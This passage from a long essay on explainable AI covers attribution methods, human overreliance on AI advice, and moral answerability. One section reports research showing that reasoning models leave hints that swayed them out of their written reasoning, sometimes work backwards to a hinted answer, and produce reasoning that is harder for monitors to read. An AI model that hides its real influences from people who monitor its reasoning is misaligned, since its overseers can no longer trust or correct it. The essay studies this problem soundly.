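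The doctor might instead plot the SHAP values for age against the ages of many patients, see that the values rise with age, and conclude that the model predicts a higher risk for older patients. This can also be wrong. In another example, the plotted values rose with age, but when the researchers raised one patient's age and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, and the age plot doesn't show those changes.

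The company that supplies the model can check for this, because it can run the model as often as necessary. To make the card, it takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, varies each one's age, and records how the predictions change. The card shows a band from the smallest change to the largest. If the band is narrow, the doctor can treat the plotted curve as roughly the effect of age on the prediction for patients like hers, but if it is wide, she knows to ignore the curve. Günther and colleagues argue that providers should have to explain this, since a doctor can't be expected to know the mathematics of SHAP. She would still have to trust the provider's calculations.

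### Planting a hint

Language models can explain themselves fluently, so the plausibility of their explanations is an especially poor guide to whether they are true to the model. Anthropic's researchers used circuit tracing to compare a model's written reasoning with its internal steps. When they asked for the square root of 0.64, they found features for the square root of 64, an intermediate step that also appeared in the written reasoning. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, writing steps that would lead to the hinted result. The method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, so failing to find a calculation does not prove that it did not happen. Applying the method also took a few hours of human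 effort per prompt, even when the prompt was only tens of words long.

A simpler test needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, mention such hints significantly more often than other language models do.

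Reasoning models still leave many influences on their answers out of their written reasoning. One test adds a hint to a question and checks whether a model that switches to the hinted answer acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Chen and colleagues ran this test on two reasoning models in 2025. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, or that the answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size made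 little difference.

The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but a claim about their own earlier answer in only 35.5%. If this pattern holds elsewhere, written reasoning is least reliable about ordinary social influences, which readers are also less likely to suspect.

All these percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His second procedure first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. For the professor hint, the judge counted 53.9% of the cases as faithful and the second procedure counted 97.3%. Evidently, the reasoning mentioned the professor nearly every time, but a mention often didn't meet the judge's standard. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier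 result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself. Written reasoning may mention a hint while checking the final answer even though the hint had no influence, so searching for mentions of the hint can make a model look more faithful than it is. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers one way this could happen, in which the hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. Researchers can look for this bias by having the model rewrite its reasoning from different points and seeing how the answers change.

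Suppose a chatbot assesses a loan application, and the applicant's neighbourhood makes it more likely to mention her missed payment in its reasoning. The sentences about the missed payment then lead to a refusal. The reasoning is faithful in that these sentences did affect the answer. But a reader would not learn from it that the chatbot might not have mentioned the same missed payment if the applicant had lived elsewhere. For somebody who wants to know whether the neighbourhood mattered, this omission is as serious as a false statement.

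Many people see only a model's final answer, not its reasoning. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, against 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, a customer who receives only the answer may not learn about the hint.

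The written reasoning of newer models may be less revealing. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so people reading it are less able to catch problems. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely. It now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including detecting unwanted behaviour from a model's internal activity when the written reasoning does not reveal it.

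One such method translates that internal activity into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe a list of internal values in words and another copy to reconstruct the values from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description preserved more information about the values. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested, although it had not written this anywhere. But a language model writes the descriptions, and its training rewards accurate reconstruction without directly rewarding truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

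### The same decision, explained differently

If an explanation depended only on the grounds for a decision, two people with the same facts and the same outcome should get much the same explanation. Veldanda (2026) tested this in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* with 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a detail about the person, usually a name suggesting a certain gender, race or religion. Five language models explained the decision in both versions, which gave 400 pairs of explanations.

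Every measure of length, tone and style differed significantly within the pairs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Veldanda tested whether the size of the gap was greater than zero, regardless of which group did better, and almost any change to a prompt will alter the wording a little. Comparing pairs of names from the same group would have shown how much variation to expect from a change of name alone.

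Comparing which group got longer explanations or more reasons is more informative. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men and gave more distinct reasons. Muslim applicants got about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christian applicants, but this result comes from only eight scenarios. Explanations for racial minorities were about two words shorter than those for white applicants, which could easily be chance. Veldanda made 25 comparisons of this kind. Four were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. The study gives some evidence that explanations are unequal, but no evidence that minorities consistently get worse ones.

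The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words with Qwen3 32B but only 12.6 with LLaMA 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. Telling it to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, did not significantly reduce the gap.

None of the models had made the decisions they explained. The prompt stated the outcome and asked for an explanation, so there was no earlier calculation for the explanation to match. The same would be true if a lender scored applicants with one model and asked a chatbot to write the refusal letters. The letters could be polite and equally detailed for everyone, but they would have no connection with the scores unless the lender gave the chatbot an accurate account of how the scoring model worked.

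### When an approximation is enough

Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. Günther and colleagues think that uninformative explanations may do little harm when people are exploring data or debugging code, but are a serious problem in legal and safety-critical settings, where people expect explanations to be reliable.

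An inaccurate explanation does less harm in debugging, because an engineer can check what it suggests. When LIME picked out "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, the engineers could count how often the word occurred in each group. If the explanation had been wrong, they would have lost a little time. It only had to suggest something worth checking, and the evidence of a fault in the classifier came from the data.

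Written reasoning can be useful to people who monitor language models for a similar reason. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that such reasoning can be highly informative even if it does not mirror the model's internal calculation. If a model writes that it will tamper with a test, the people monitoring it can intervene without knowing whether it has written down everything that influenced it. But they cannot conclude from harmless-looking reasoning that there is no need to intervene, because models in the hint experiments often failed to mention what had influenced them.

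A refused borrower has much less room for error because she usually receives one explanation and can neither run the model again nor look at the data. If the explanation is wrong about what would change the decision, she may save for two years and be refused again. An approximate explanation could still help her if the lender had tested how well it matches the model for people like her and told her the result.

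## What do users, engineers and regulators want from explanations, and do they get it?

People other than the refused woman might ask why she scored 50. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues point out in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) that the approach that works best for one person who asks may not work for another.

### Users who decide with AI advice

People who make decisions with an AI system's advice want to know when to rely on it. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) defines appropriate reliance as following the model's estimate when it is better than one's own, and not when it is worse. Following worse advice is overreliance, and ignoring better advice is underreliance. Agreement with the model is therefore weak evidence of appropriate reliance. A loan officer who always agrees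 with a model that is right 84% of the time will also be right 84% of the time, so the lender gains no accuracy by employing her.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with AI. About 100 people in each group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. The model got 42 of the 50 right (84%), and people working alone got 82%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence got 89%, which beat both the model and the people working alone. Those who also saw the words that LIME had picked out as most influential got 88%.

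This average combines two opposite effects. The highlighted words made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong, so people became more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same happened with law school entrance exam questions, for which a researcher had condensed the explanations from a textbook. In the review tasks, phrases chosen by a person worked no better than LIME's, so poor explanation methods can't be the whole problem.

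Unfaithful explanations can't be the whole problem either. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a model that predicted New York apartment prices from a weighted sum of either two or eight facts. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants saw the model itself, with its weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they were no better at following its predictions when they should have, although the predictions were more accurate than their own.

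In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a model priced apartments far too high when they had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights were less likely to correct these prices. When the researchers added a note saying that the apartments were unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. They suspect that the weights overloaded people with information, so they didn't notice the bathrooms. This complicates the advice to use readable models. A readable model may well be easier to audit, but a user who understands it can still miss its mistakes.

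### What the pooled evidence shows

Meta-analyses combine experiments like these by putting their results on a common scale. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. One version, Hedges' *g*, corrects for small samples.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI help did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI system provided an explanation made no significant difference.

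People's own skill at the task made a large difference to whether they and the model did better together than either did alone. In one set of experiments with the same design, people alone correctly spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews, the model 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone got 81% right, the model again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know more than the model are also better at telling when it is wrong. If so, explanations have to help people who know less than the model, who also have the least knowledge to check an explanation against.

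*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a newer meta-analysis by the same team, which AI agents update automatically. It draws on 420 papers and covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. The results are similar to the earlier ones: people working with AI showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone, but a loss of 0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone. This time, however, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI system gave an explanation.

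That result is weaker evidence for explanations than it sounds. It comes from comparing experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and these may also have differed in their tasks, participants or AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. To find out what an explanation adds, researchers need to give two groups the same advice and explain it to only one.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments that did this, with 7,706 participants in total. Explanations improved performance by 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The effect also shrinks as the quality of the experiments rises:

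| Risk of bias in the experiment | Effect of adding explanations |
|---|---|
| High | 0.28 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| Low | 0.05, not significant |

Feature attributions did slightly better than counterfactuals, but the difference between types of explanation could easily be due to chance. By comparison, AI advice with an explanation improved on no advice by 0.52, so nearly all the benefit comes from the advice rather than the explanation. Haag counted only accuracy in choosing between set options, and left out studies where people saw explanations after the task to learn from them. Explanations may help more with learning than with a single decision.

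### Doctors

Overreliance can do the most harm in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product a good reputation, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers gave no explanations with the suggestions, but the experiment shows how much overreliance an explanation would have to correct.

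There is little sign that explanations make doctors safer. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations in medical imaging, in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Roughly three-quarters of the studies that measured trust or understanding reported an improvement. Only six directly tested whether explanations made doctors safer, for instance by including cases that the model got wrong. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, doctors followed the model's answer in 86% of the cases that had been deliberately misclassified.

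The better studies in the review found little benefit from explanations. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans on their own, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, 28 clinicians found the explanations harder to understand as they became more detailed, and agreed less on the diagnosis. The only study to test explanations live, with 45 doctors in an emergency department, found that the explanations didn't change the doctors' diagnoses at all. The rest of the evidence is mostly poor. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, usually because so few clinicians took part.

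Averages can also hide large differences between clinicians. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. On their own, the clinicians were off by 23.5 days on average. Seeing the model's estimate reduced the error to 15.7 days. Adding an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of earlier images reduced it to 14.3 days, but with so few people that change could be chance. Some clinicians got worse when they saw the explanations. One went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to agreeing on 98%, and another went from 97% to 69%. Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so on average the clinicians would have done better to copy it.

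Some studies have found benefits. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites one in which clinicians who saw explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The format may also matter, because a diagnosis with a confidence level, such as "pneumonia, 60%", is easier to act on than a coloured patch on a heatmap. In an experiment described in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays became less accurate when they saw a heatmap, and more accurate again when they saw the system's diagnosis and confidence level.

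Clinicians often say they want something other than a heatmap or a list of numbers. In *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) found that the health professionals they studied preferred explanations that fit the clinical context. They imagine a system that recommends a lower dose of blood pressure medication. A feature attribution might assign +0.12 to the patient's age and +0.15 to her kidney tests. A language model could instead write that her readings have been good for a month and her kidneys are getting weaker, so a lower dose makes sense.

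But a language model can write this sentence whether or not the kidney tests affected the recommendation. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that their approach puts communication ahead of technical transparency. A doctor could still check the sentence against the patient's chart, but she shouldn't treat it as evidence that the system is working properly.

Explanations of simple models can be both readable and faithful to the calculation. Berman (2026), in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, noticed that doctors tend to explain a judgment by giving one premise and leaving the listener to supply the rest, as in "the operation will probably help, because she is young". He found a way to generate such sentences from statistical models that add up weighted inputs, and proved that the conclusions a listener would naturally draw are true of the model. Orthopaedic surgeons in a workshop found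 the sentences informative and interpreted them correctly. This doesn't show that the surgeons would have made better decisions, and the proof doesn't apply to large neural networks.

### Can anything reduce overreliance?

One possible reason for these results is that checking takes effort. A loan officer who reads "missed payment on file" can check the file, but a radiologist who sees a heatmap has to read the scan again, which is the work the system was supposed to save her. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, summarises five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. This would account for many of the disappointing results, because most explanations show what influenced the model and leave the user to work out whether its answer is right.

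Another remedy is to make people commit to their own judgment before they see the model's, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions this has reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations have. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly found that when participants priced the apartments themselves before seeing the model, those who could see its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. But in a study of 373 people assessing whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased advice, especially among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

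Designers can also show people the evidence behind an answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers a series of claims, each with an AI system's verdict and the two documents the system had used. Participants had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also got a written explanation. Participants most often named the documents as the most useful information, whatever else they saw and whether or not the system was right. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak.

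Warren and colleagues had put the documents on the same screen, one click away. People follow links to outside sources much less when chatbots offer them. In an earlier study the researchers cite, participants opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time. The researchers also had to redesign their own task after a trial run, because people with unlimited time read the documents and ignored the AI system altogether. Ignoring the system prevents overreliance, but it also gives up whatever the system could have contributed.

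A more radical idea is to drop the recommendation. The system lays out the evidence for and against each possible answer, and the person decides. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested a version of this with 290 people, who looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a certain theme was present. The AI system was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same in every group, so the researchers looked at what kinds of mistakes people made, using two measures from signal detection theory:

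*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of real themes that a person finds, *F* is the share of absent themes that she wrongly reports, and *Z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well she tells real themes from absent ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence she needs before she reports a theme.

Suppose two analysts each examine 200 files, half of which match a suspect. A cautious analyst finds 60 of the matches and raises 20 false alarms. A bolder one finds 80 and raises 40. Both are right about 140 files and have a *d′* of 1.1, but *c* is +0.3 for the cautious analyst and −0.3 for the bolder one. An accuracy score would not distinguish them, although the bolder one accuses twice as many innocent people.

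Compared with people who had no AI help, participants who got only a recommendation lowered their threshold by 0.19, and those who also got an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant, and took about two-thirds longer than those who got only a recommendation. Knowing more about the task did not prevent the shift.

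Each of these figures has a standard error of 0.06, so Benk and Miller have good evidence that a recommendation with an explanation lowers the threshold more than evidence alone does, but much weaker evidence that a recommendation without one does. A lower threshold is not always bad, because people without AI help were so cautious in this task that they missed many real themes. Still, explanations changed how much proof people demanded without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and an organisation that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the change.

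The two medical studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues that found safer decisions both included a measure to counter blind agreement. One deliberately added friction, and the other presented contrasting explanations. But reducing blind agreement helps only if people can then find the right answer themselves. Bansal and colleagues tried an approach similar to the second, highlighting evidence both for and against the model's answer when its confidence was low. People appropriately agreed with the model less often in those cases, but overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

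### Engineers looking for faults

An engineer wants to know whether the model has learned something it shouldn't have and whether the data contains errors. She succeeds if she finds and fixes the fault. LIME revealed one such fault when it showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting".

That fault was unusually easy to see because it consisted of a word, and LIME lists words. Suppose instead that a network learns to detect pneumonia partly from the type of X-ray machine, because the sickest patients are X-rayed in bed with a portable one. If the portable machine prints a label in the corner of the image, a saliency map may highlight the label. If the machine only makes the whole image slightly grainier, the map may highlight the lungs, and the engineer will conclude that the model is working properly. To catch the problem, she would have to suspect the grain without any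 help from the map, then test the model by adding grain to clean images and checking whether its predictions change.

The evidence is consistent with this worry. Nicolson and colleagues cite work that found explanations ineffective at revealing spurious correlations, which are cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with it. They also cite a finding that saliency methods are worse at locating abnormalities in medical images than networks designed for the purpose. An engineer who checks whether a saliency map highlights the tumour may therefore blame the model for an error in the map.

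Explanations can also lead experts to trust a model too much. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which this happened to data scientists who were deciding whether to put models into use. The beer reviewers made the same error, but the consequences are larger here because a data scientist who approves a faulty model exposes everyone it is used on to its errors. Disagreement between explanation methods adds to the danger, because an engineer who can choose among explanations will tend to pick one that makes the model look sensible.

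Explanations are even less suited to finding errors in the data. The woman who was refused says she made the payment that her file shows as missed. That entry lowered her score by the same amount whether or not it was correct. An attribution shows the engineer how much the model relied on the entry, but somebody has to compare it with the bank's payment records to find out whether it is correct.

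An engineer can still use an attribution to decide which entries to check. If missed payments decide most refusals, the lender should check those first. Simple warnings may be at least as useful. In the pricing experiments, the note about unusual apartments removed the disadvantage that came from seeing the weights, and it required only a check for cases unlike the rest, not an explanation of the model. The participants were laypeople rather than engineers, but a similar check on a training set would take little effort.

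The case for using explanations in debugging therefore rests mostly on individual successes. An engineer would be wrong to take a clean-looking explanation as a sign that the model has no faults.

### Regulators checking many cases

A regulator inspecting a lender wants to know whether all its decisions comply with the law. An explanation of one refusal can help only if that refusal is part of a pattern, which is hard to see by examining one case at a time.

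Suppose one in a hundred refusals rests on a false entry in the applicant's file. An inspector who reads 20 refusals chosen at random has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of finding none of these, and she would need to read about 300 to cut that chance to 5%. Even if she read one, its explanation would look like the others, because it would accurately list the low income and missed payment on file.

Discrimination can be just as hard to see. The lender might refuse 10% of applicants from one district and 25% from another. If every refused applicant has a low income and a missed payment on record, the explanations are all accurate and none mentions the district. The inspector will notice the difference only if she compares refusal rates by district. She can then ask whether payments from the second district are more likely to go unrecorded, or whether people there actually miss more of them.

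For work like this, documentation, test results and logs are more useful than explanations of single cases. Documentation can show what the model is for, where its training data came from, who set the threshold at 65 and what alternatives they considered. An explanation of a single score covers none of this, because it takes the model and the threshold as given. Test results show how often the model is wrong, and for whom. Logs show what happened after the model went into use, including how often staff overruled it.

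Some medical researchers have made the same argument about AI in hospitals. Nicolson and colleagues quote a call for "rigorous internal and external validation" as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. A hospital can test a model on its own patients to make sure it works for them. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, note that several scholars consider explanation a distraction from this kind of testing.

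Good logs would also let a regulator measure overreliance. The lender would have to record the loan officer's own judgment before she sees the score, then the score, her final decision and what happened to the loan. Anyone with these four entries could count how often she gave up a correct judgment for a wrong score, calculate her threshold as Benk and Miller did, and see whether it has drifted since the lender introduced the system. Even a faithful explanation of a single decision does not contain this information.

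Lenders' logs have a serious gap, though. They record whether approved borrowers repaid, but not whether refused applicants would have. A lender can therefore learn from its logs that it approved too many bad loans, but not that it refused too many good ones, unless it sometimes lends to people it would normally refuse. The problem is milder in hospitals, because many patients return and their later scans show whether the diagnosis was right.

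Explanation methods can still help a regulator who uses them in bulk. She could ask the lender to calculate attributions for every application and list those in which the district had a large effect, or she could submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the district. The second method is better because it doesn't depend on a reference that the lender might have chosen to its own advantage. Meske and colleagues say that attribution methods serve auditing and regulatory compliance as well as debugging, which is plausible for uses like these. But none of the experiments described above tested inspectors, so the case for any particular tool is based on reasoning about what it can reveal rather than on trials.

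### Affected persons

The refused woman wants the lender to correct her file, and a better estimate of when to trust the model would not help her. Another applicant, whose file is accurate, may want to know what to do before she applies again. Both may also want the lender to treat them as people whose circumstances matter. This is harder to measure than accuracy, but it came up strongly when researchers asked.

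Woodruff and colleagues, from Google and the market research company Ipsos, held five workshops of twelve people each in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in late 2019. After an hour's introduction to AI, participants discussed imaginary organisations that were choosing between three systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit or assisting the police. The systems differed mainly in accuracy and in whether they offered features such as explanations, a right of appeal or human oversight.

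Participants saw AI as good at mechanical tasks and rigid in applying criteria, but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgments. They thought automated decisions would be less flexible and less compassionate than human ones. Woodruff and colleagues introduce the term "negotiability" for what people feared losing, the chance to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system when it doesn't fit. An applicant who missed a payment because she was in hospital might hope that a loan officer would take this into account. But the lender's table has no column for the reason, so an explanation of her score would only confirm that it wasn't considered.

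The workshops are weak evidence of what people want after a real refusal. Most participants did not see the situations they discussed as part of their daily lives, and 60 people across four countries can't represent the public in any of them. Attitudes may also have changed a lot since 2019, now that so many people use AI. The workshops are better evidence that explanation is only one of several things people want than of how much they want each.

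What people want also depends on what is at stake. Woodruff and colleagues describe earlier citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, in which members of the public heard from experts before giving their views. The jurors put accuracy ahead of explanations in healthcare, but not in the non-medical cases. One likely reason is that a patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis, while a borrower and a lender may disagree about what the right decision is. People have more reason to ask for an explanation when they suspect the decision-maker's interests differ from their own.

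People affected by a system's decisions often have to ask its user for an explanation, and the user may not have one. In 2020, the Swedish public employment service introduced a neural network that estimates how likely a jobseeker is to find work within six months and recommends what support to offer. According to Berman, the system shows the caseworker ten factors that influenced the assessment, such as how long the person has been unemployed and where they live, but not whether each factor counted for or against the jobseeker. One caseworker said that you sometimes can't understand "what tilts the scale" when the answer is no. A jobseeker who asks this caseworker why she was refused support is unlikely to learn more than the caseworker knows.

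The list of ten factors fails on all three counts. It names the facts the system used but not their values, so a jobseeker can't check whether they are correct. It doesn't show whether each factor helped or hurt her, so she can't tell what would improve her chances. It also leaves the caseworker unable to discuss the decision with her. Counterfactuals were designed to give better guidance, and a well-tested one can. Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, object that this kind of advice is still one-sided, because the person has little or no say in the steps the system proposes. Research on how people explain things to one another suggests that they want a conversation where they can ask further questions.

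A chatbot could now hold that conversation, and many people might find it more satisfying than a letter, but satisfaction is a poor measure of success. Explanations can make people more trusting and content, as Woodruff and colleagues note. A lender benefits when refused applicants are content, but the woman with the false entry benefits only if somebody looks at her payment records. To judge explanations from her side, researchers would have to count how many people with errors in their files found them, and how many who followed the advice got a loan the next time.

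| Party | Aim | Method used | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, such as loan officers and doctors | Follow good advice and reject bad advice | Highlighted words, feature attributions, heatmaps and similar past cases | Strong evidence that the average gain over unexplained advice is very small (Haag). Few and conflicting tests of safety in medical imaging (Ud Din and colleagues) |
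| Engineers | Find faults in the model and errors in the data | LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, followed by tests on the model | Convincing individual successes. Weak for faults that nobody suspects |
| Regulators | Check that an organisation complies with the law across many decisions | Documentation, tests and logs, with explanation methods run in bulk | Good arguments, but little experimental evidence about inspectors |
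| Affected persons | Correct errors, learn what to do next and be treated with respect | Lists of main factors, and counterfactuals | Weak. Workshops about imaginary decisions show a wish for flexibility as well as explanation (Woodruff and colleagues) |

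## How does answering for a decision differ from explaining it and from being held to account?

Even if the refused woman gets a perfect explanation of her score, she can object that a lender shouldn't refuse people because of an entry nobody has checked. More detail about the score would not answer her objection. Somebody at the lender has to say why it was right to rely on the entry, or admit that it wasn't. Philosophers have long studied demands like hers as part of a debate about what moral responsibility is, mostly with individual people in mind rather than companies or machines.

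### Responsibility as openness to a demand

Smith (2012) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that to be morally responsible for something is to be open in principle to demands to justify it. We can ask for an explanation of why a person is short, but we can't sensibly ask her to justify her height. We can ask her to justify lying to a friend, because the lie reflects her judgment about what counted in its favour. Smith calls these evaluative judgments, and thinks we are answerable for whatever reflects them.

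Answerability covers more than deliberate acts, because what a person notices or forgets can also reflect what she considers important. If the lender's credit manager never thought of checking disputed entries, she never decided against it. On Smith's account, she may still have to justify the omission if it shows that she gave little weight to the harm a false entry can do.

The words "in principle" cover cases where nobody is in a position to make the demand. Someone can also be answerable without being at fault. The credit manager is open to criticism only if she has violated some moral norm, and she may have a good justification.

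Smith's view grew out of T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), but she notes that he no longer ties moral appraisal to an implicit demand for justification. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) now thinks blame covers too many different reactions to be a good starting point. He prefers to take one reaction at a time and ask what would make it appropriate. He still explains right and wrong through reasons that people could give one another. Roughly, an act is wrong if people have sufficient reason to reject principles that would permit it. The refused woman could complain in these terms that people in her position have sufficient reason to reject a principle that lets lenders act on unchecked entries. The scoring table can't show whether they do.

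### Can someone be answerable without having an answer?

Smith was replying to Shoemaker, who objects in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that she and Scanlon merge or neglect three different kinds of responsibility. Something is attributable to a person if it reflects who she is, so that others can call her generous or cowardly because of it. She is answerable for it if others can assess the reasons she took to justify it. She is accountable if others may sanction her for violating the basic demands of a relationship. Sanctions range from expressions of resentment to public shaming or worse.

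Shoemaker separates attributability from answerability with the example of a mother who still cares about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her love reveals something about who she is, but she doesn't base it on reasons and can't reason herself out of it. Shoemaker thinks a demand for justification makes sense only if the person can offer one. The mother can't, so her love is attributable to her even though she is not answerable for it.

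Smith suspects that the mother does have reasons for her love. A woman who had given the same son up for adoption at birth would presumably not feel it, which suggests that the mother is responding to their history together. Smith concedes that such examples can't settle the disagreement. Her stronger objection is that Shoemaker's test for attributability is too broad. If a trait only has to explain someone's motives and attitudes, people would be responsible for having obsessive-compulsive disorder. Yet someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital will take it back on learning that Joe has a severe form of the disorder.

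Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, accepts that the mother has no justification to offer but denies that this makes her unanswerable. He draws on the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, who analysed the question "Why?" as a way of asking what good a person saw in an action. Sometimes a person can reject the question. If a man pumps water into a house without knowing that someone has poisoned it, we have no grounds for asking him to justify pumping poison, though it may be fair to ask him to justify his ignorance. But a petty thief who says "I just felt like it" admits that he stole something and that the question is fair, even though he has no answer to it.

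Hubbs argues that people can ask "Why?" for at least two purposes. They may want to learn a person's reasons, in which case it is pointless to ask someone who has none. They may also want the person to defend what she did or, failing that, to disavow it. Disavowing an intention means giving it up, and disavowing an action under way means stopping. A thief can't undo a past theft, but he can disavow it by accepting that it was wrong. A mother can likewise admit that her love is unjustified, even if she still feels it. For Hubbs, being answerable means being "responsible for defending or disavowing", so people can be answerable even when they have no defence.

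One could object that a disavowal is worth little if the mother can't control her love and nothing changes. Hubbs replies that making control the test begs the question, because Smith developed her theory partly to cover attitudes that people don't control. Even if the objection holds for the mother, it has little force for a lender, which can reverse a refusal that its staff can't defend.

An explanation method can help with the request for information by showing how far the missed payment lowered the woman's score. It is up to people at the lender to defend the refusal or withdraw it. A loan officer who didn't know that the entry was false is in much the same position as the man at the pump. The officer can reject the question of why she turned away somebody who had paid, but the woman can still ask why the officer didn't check.

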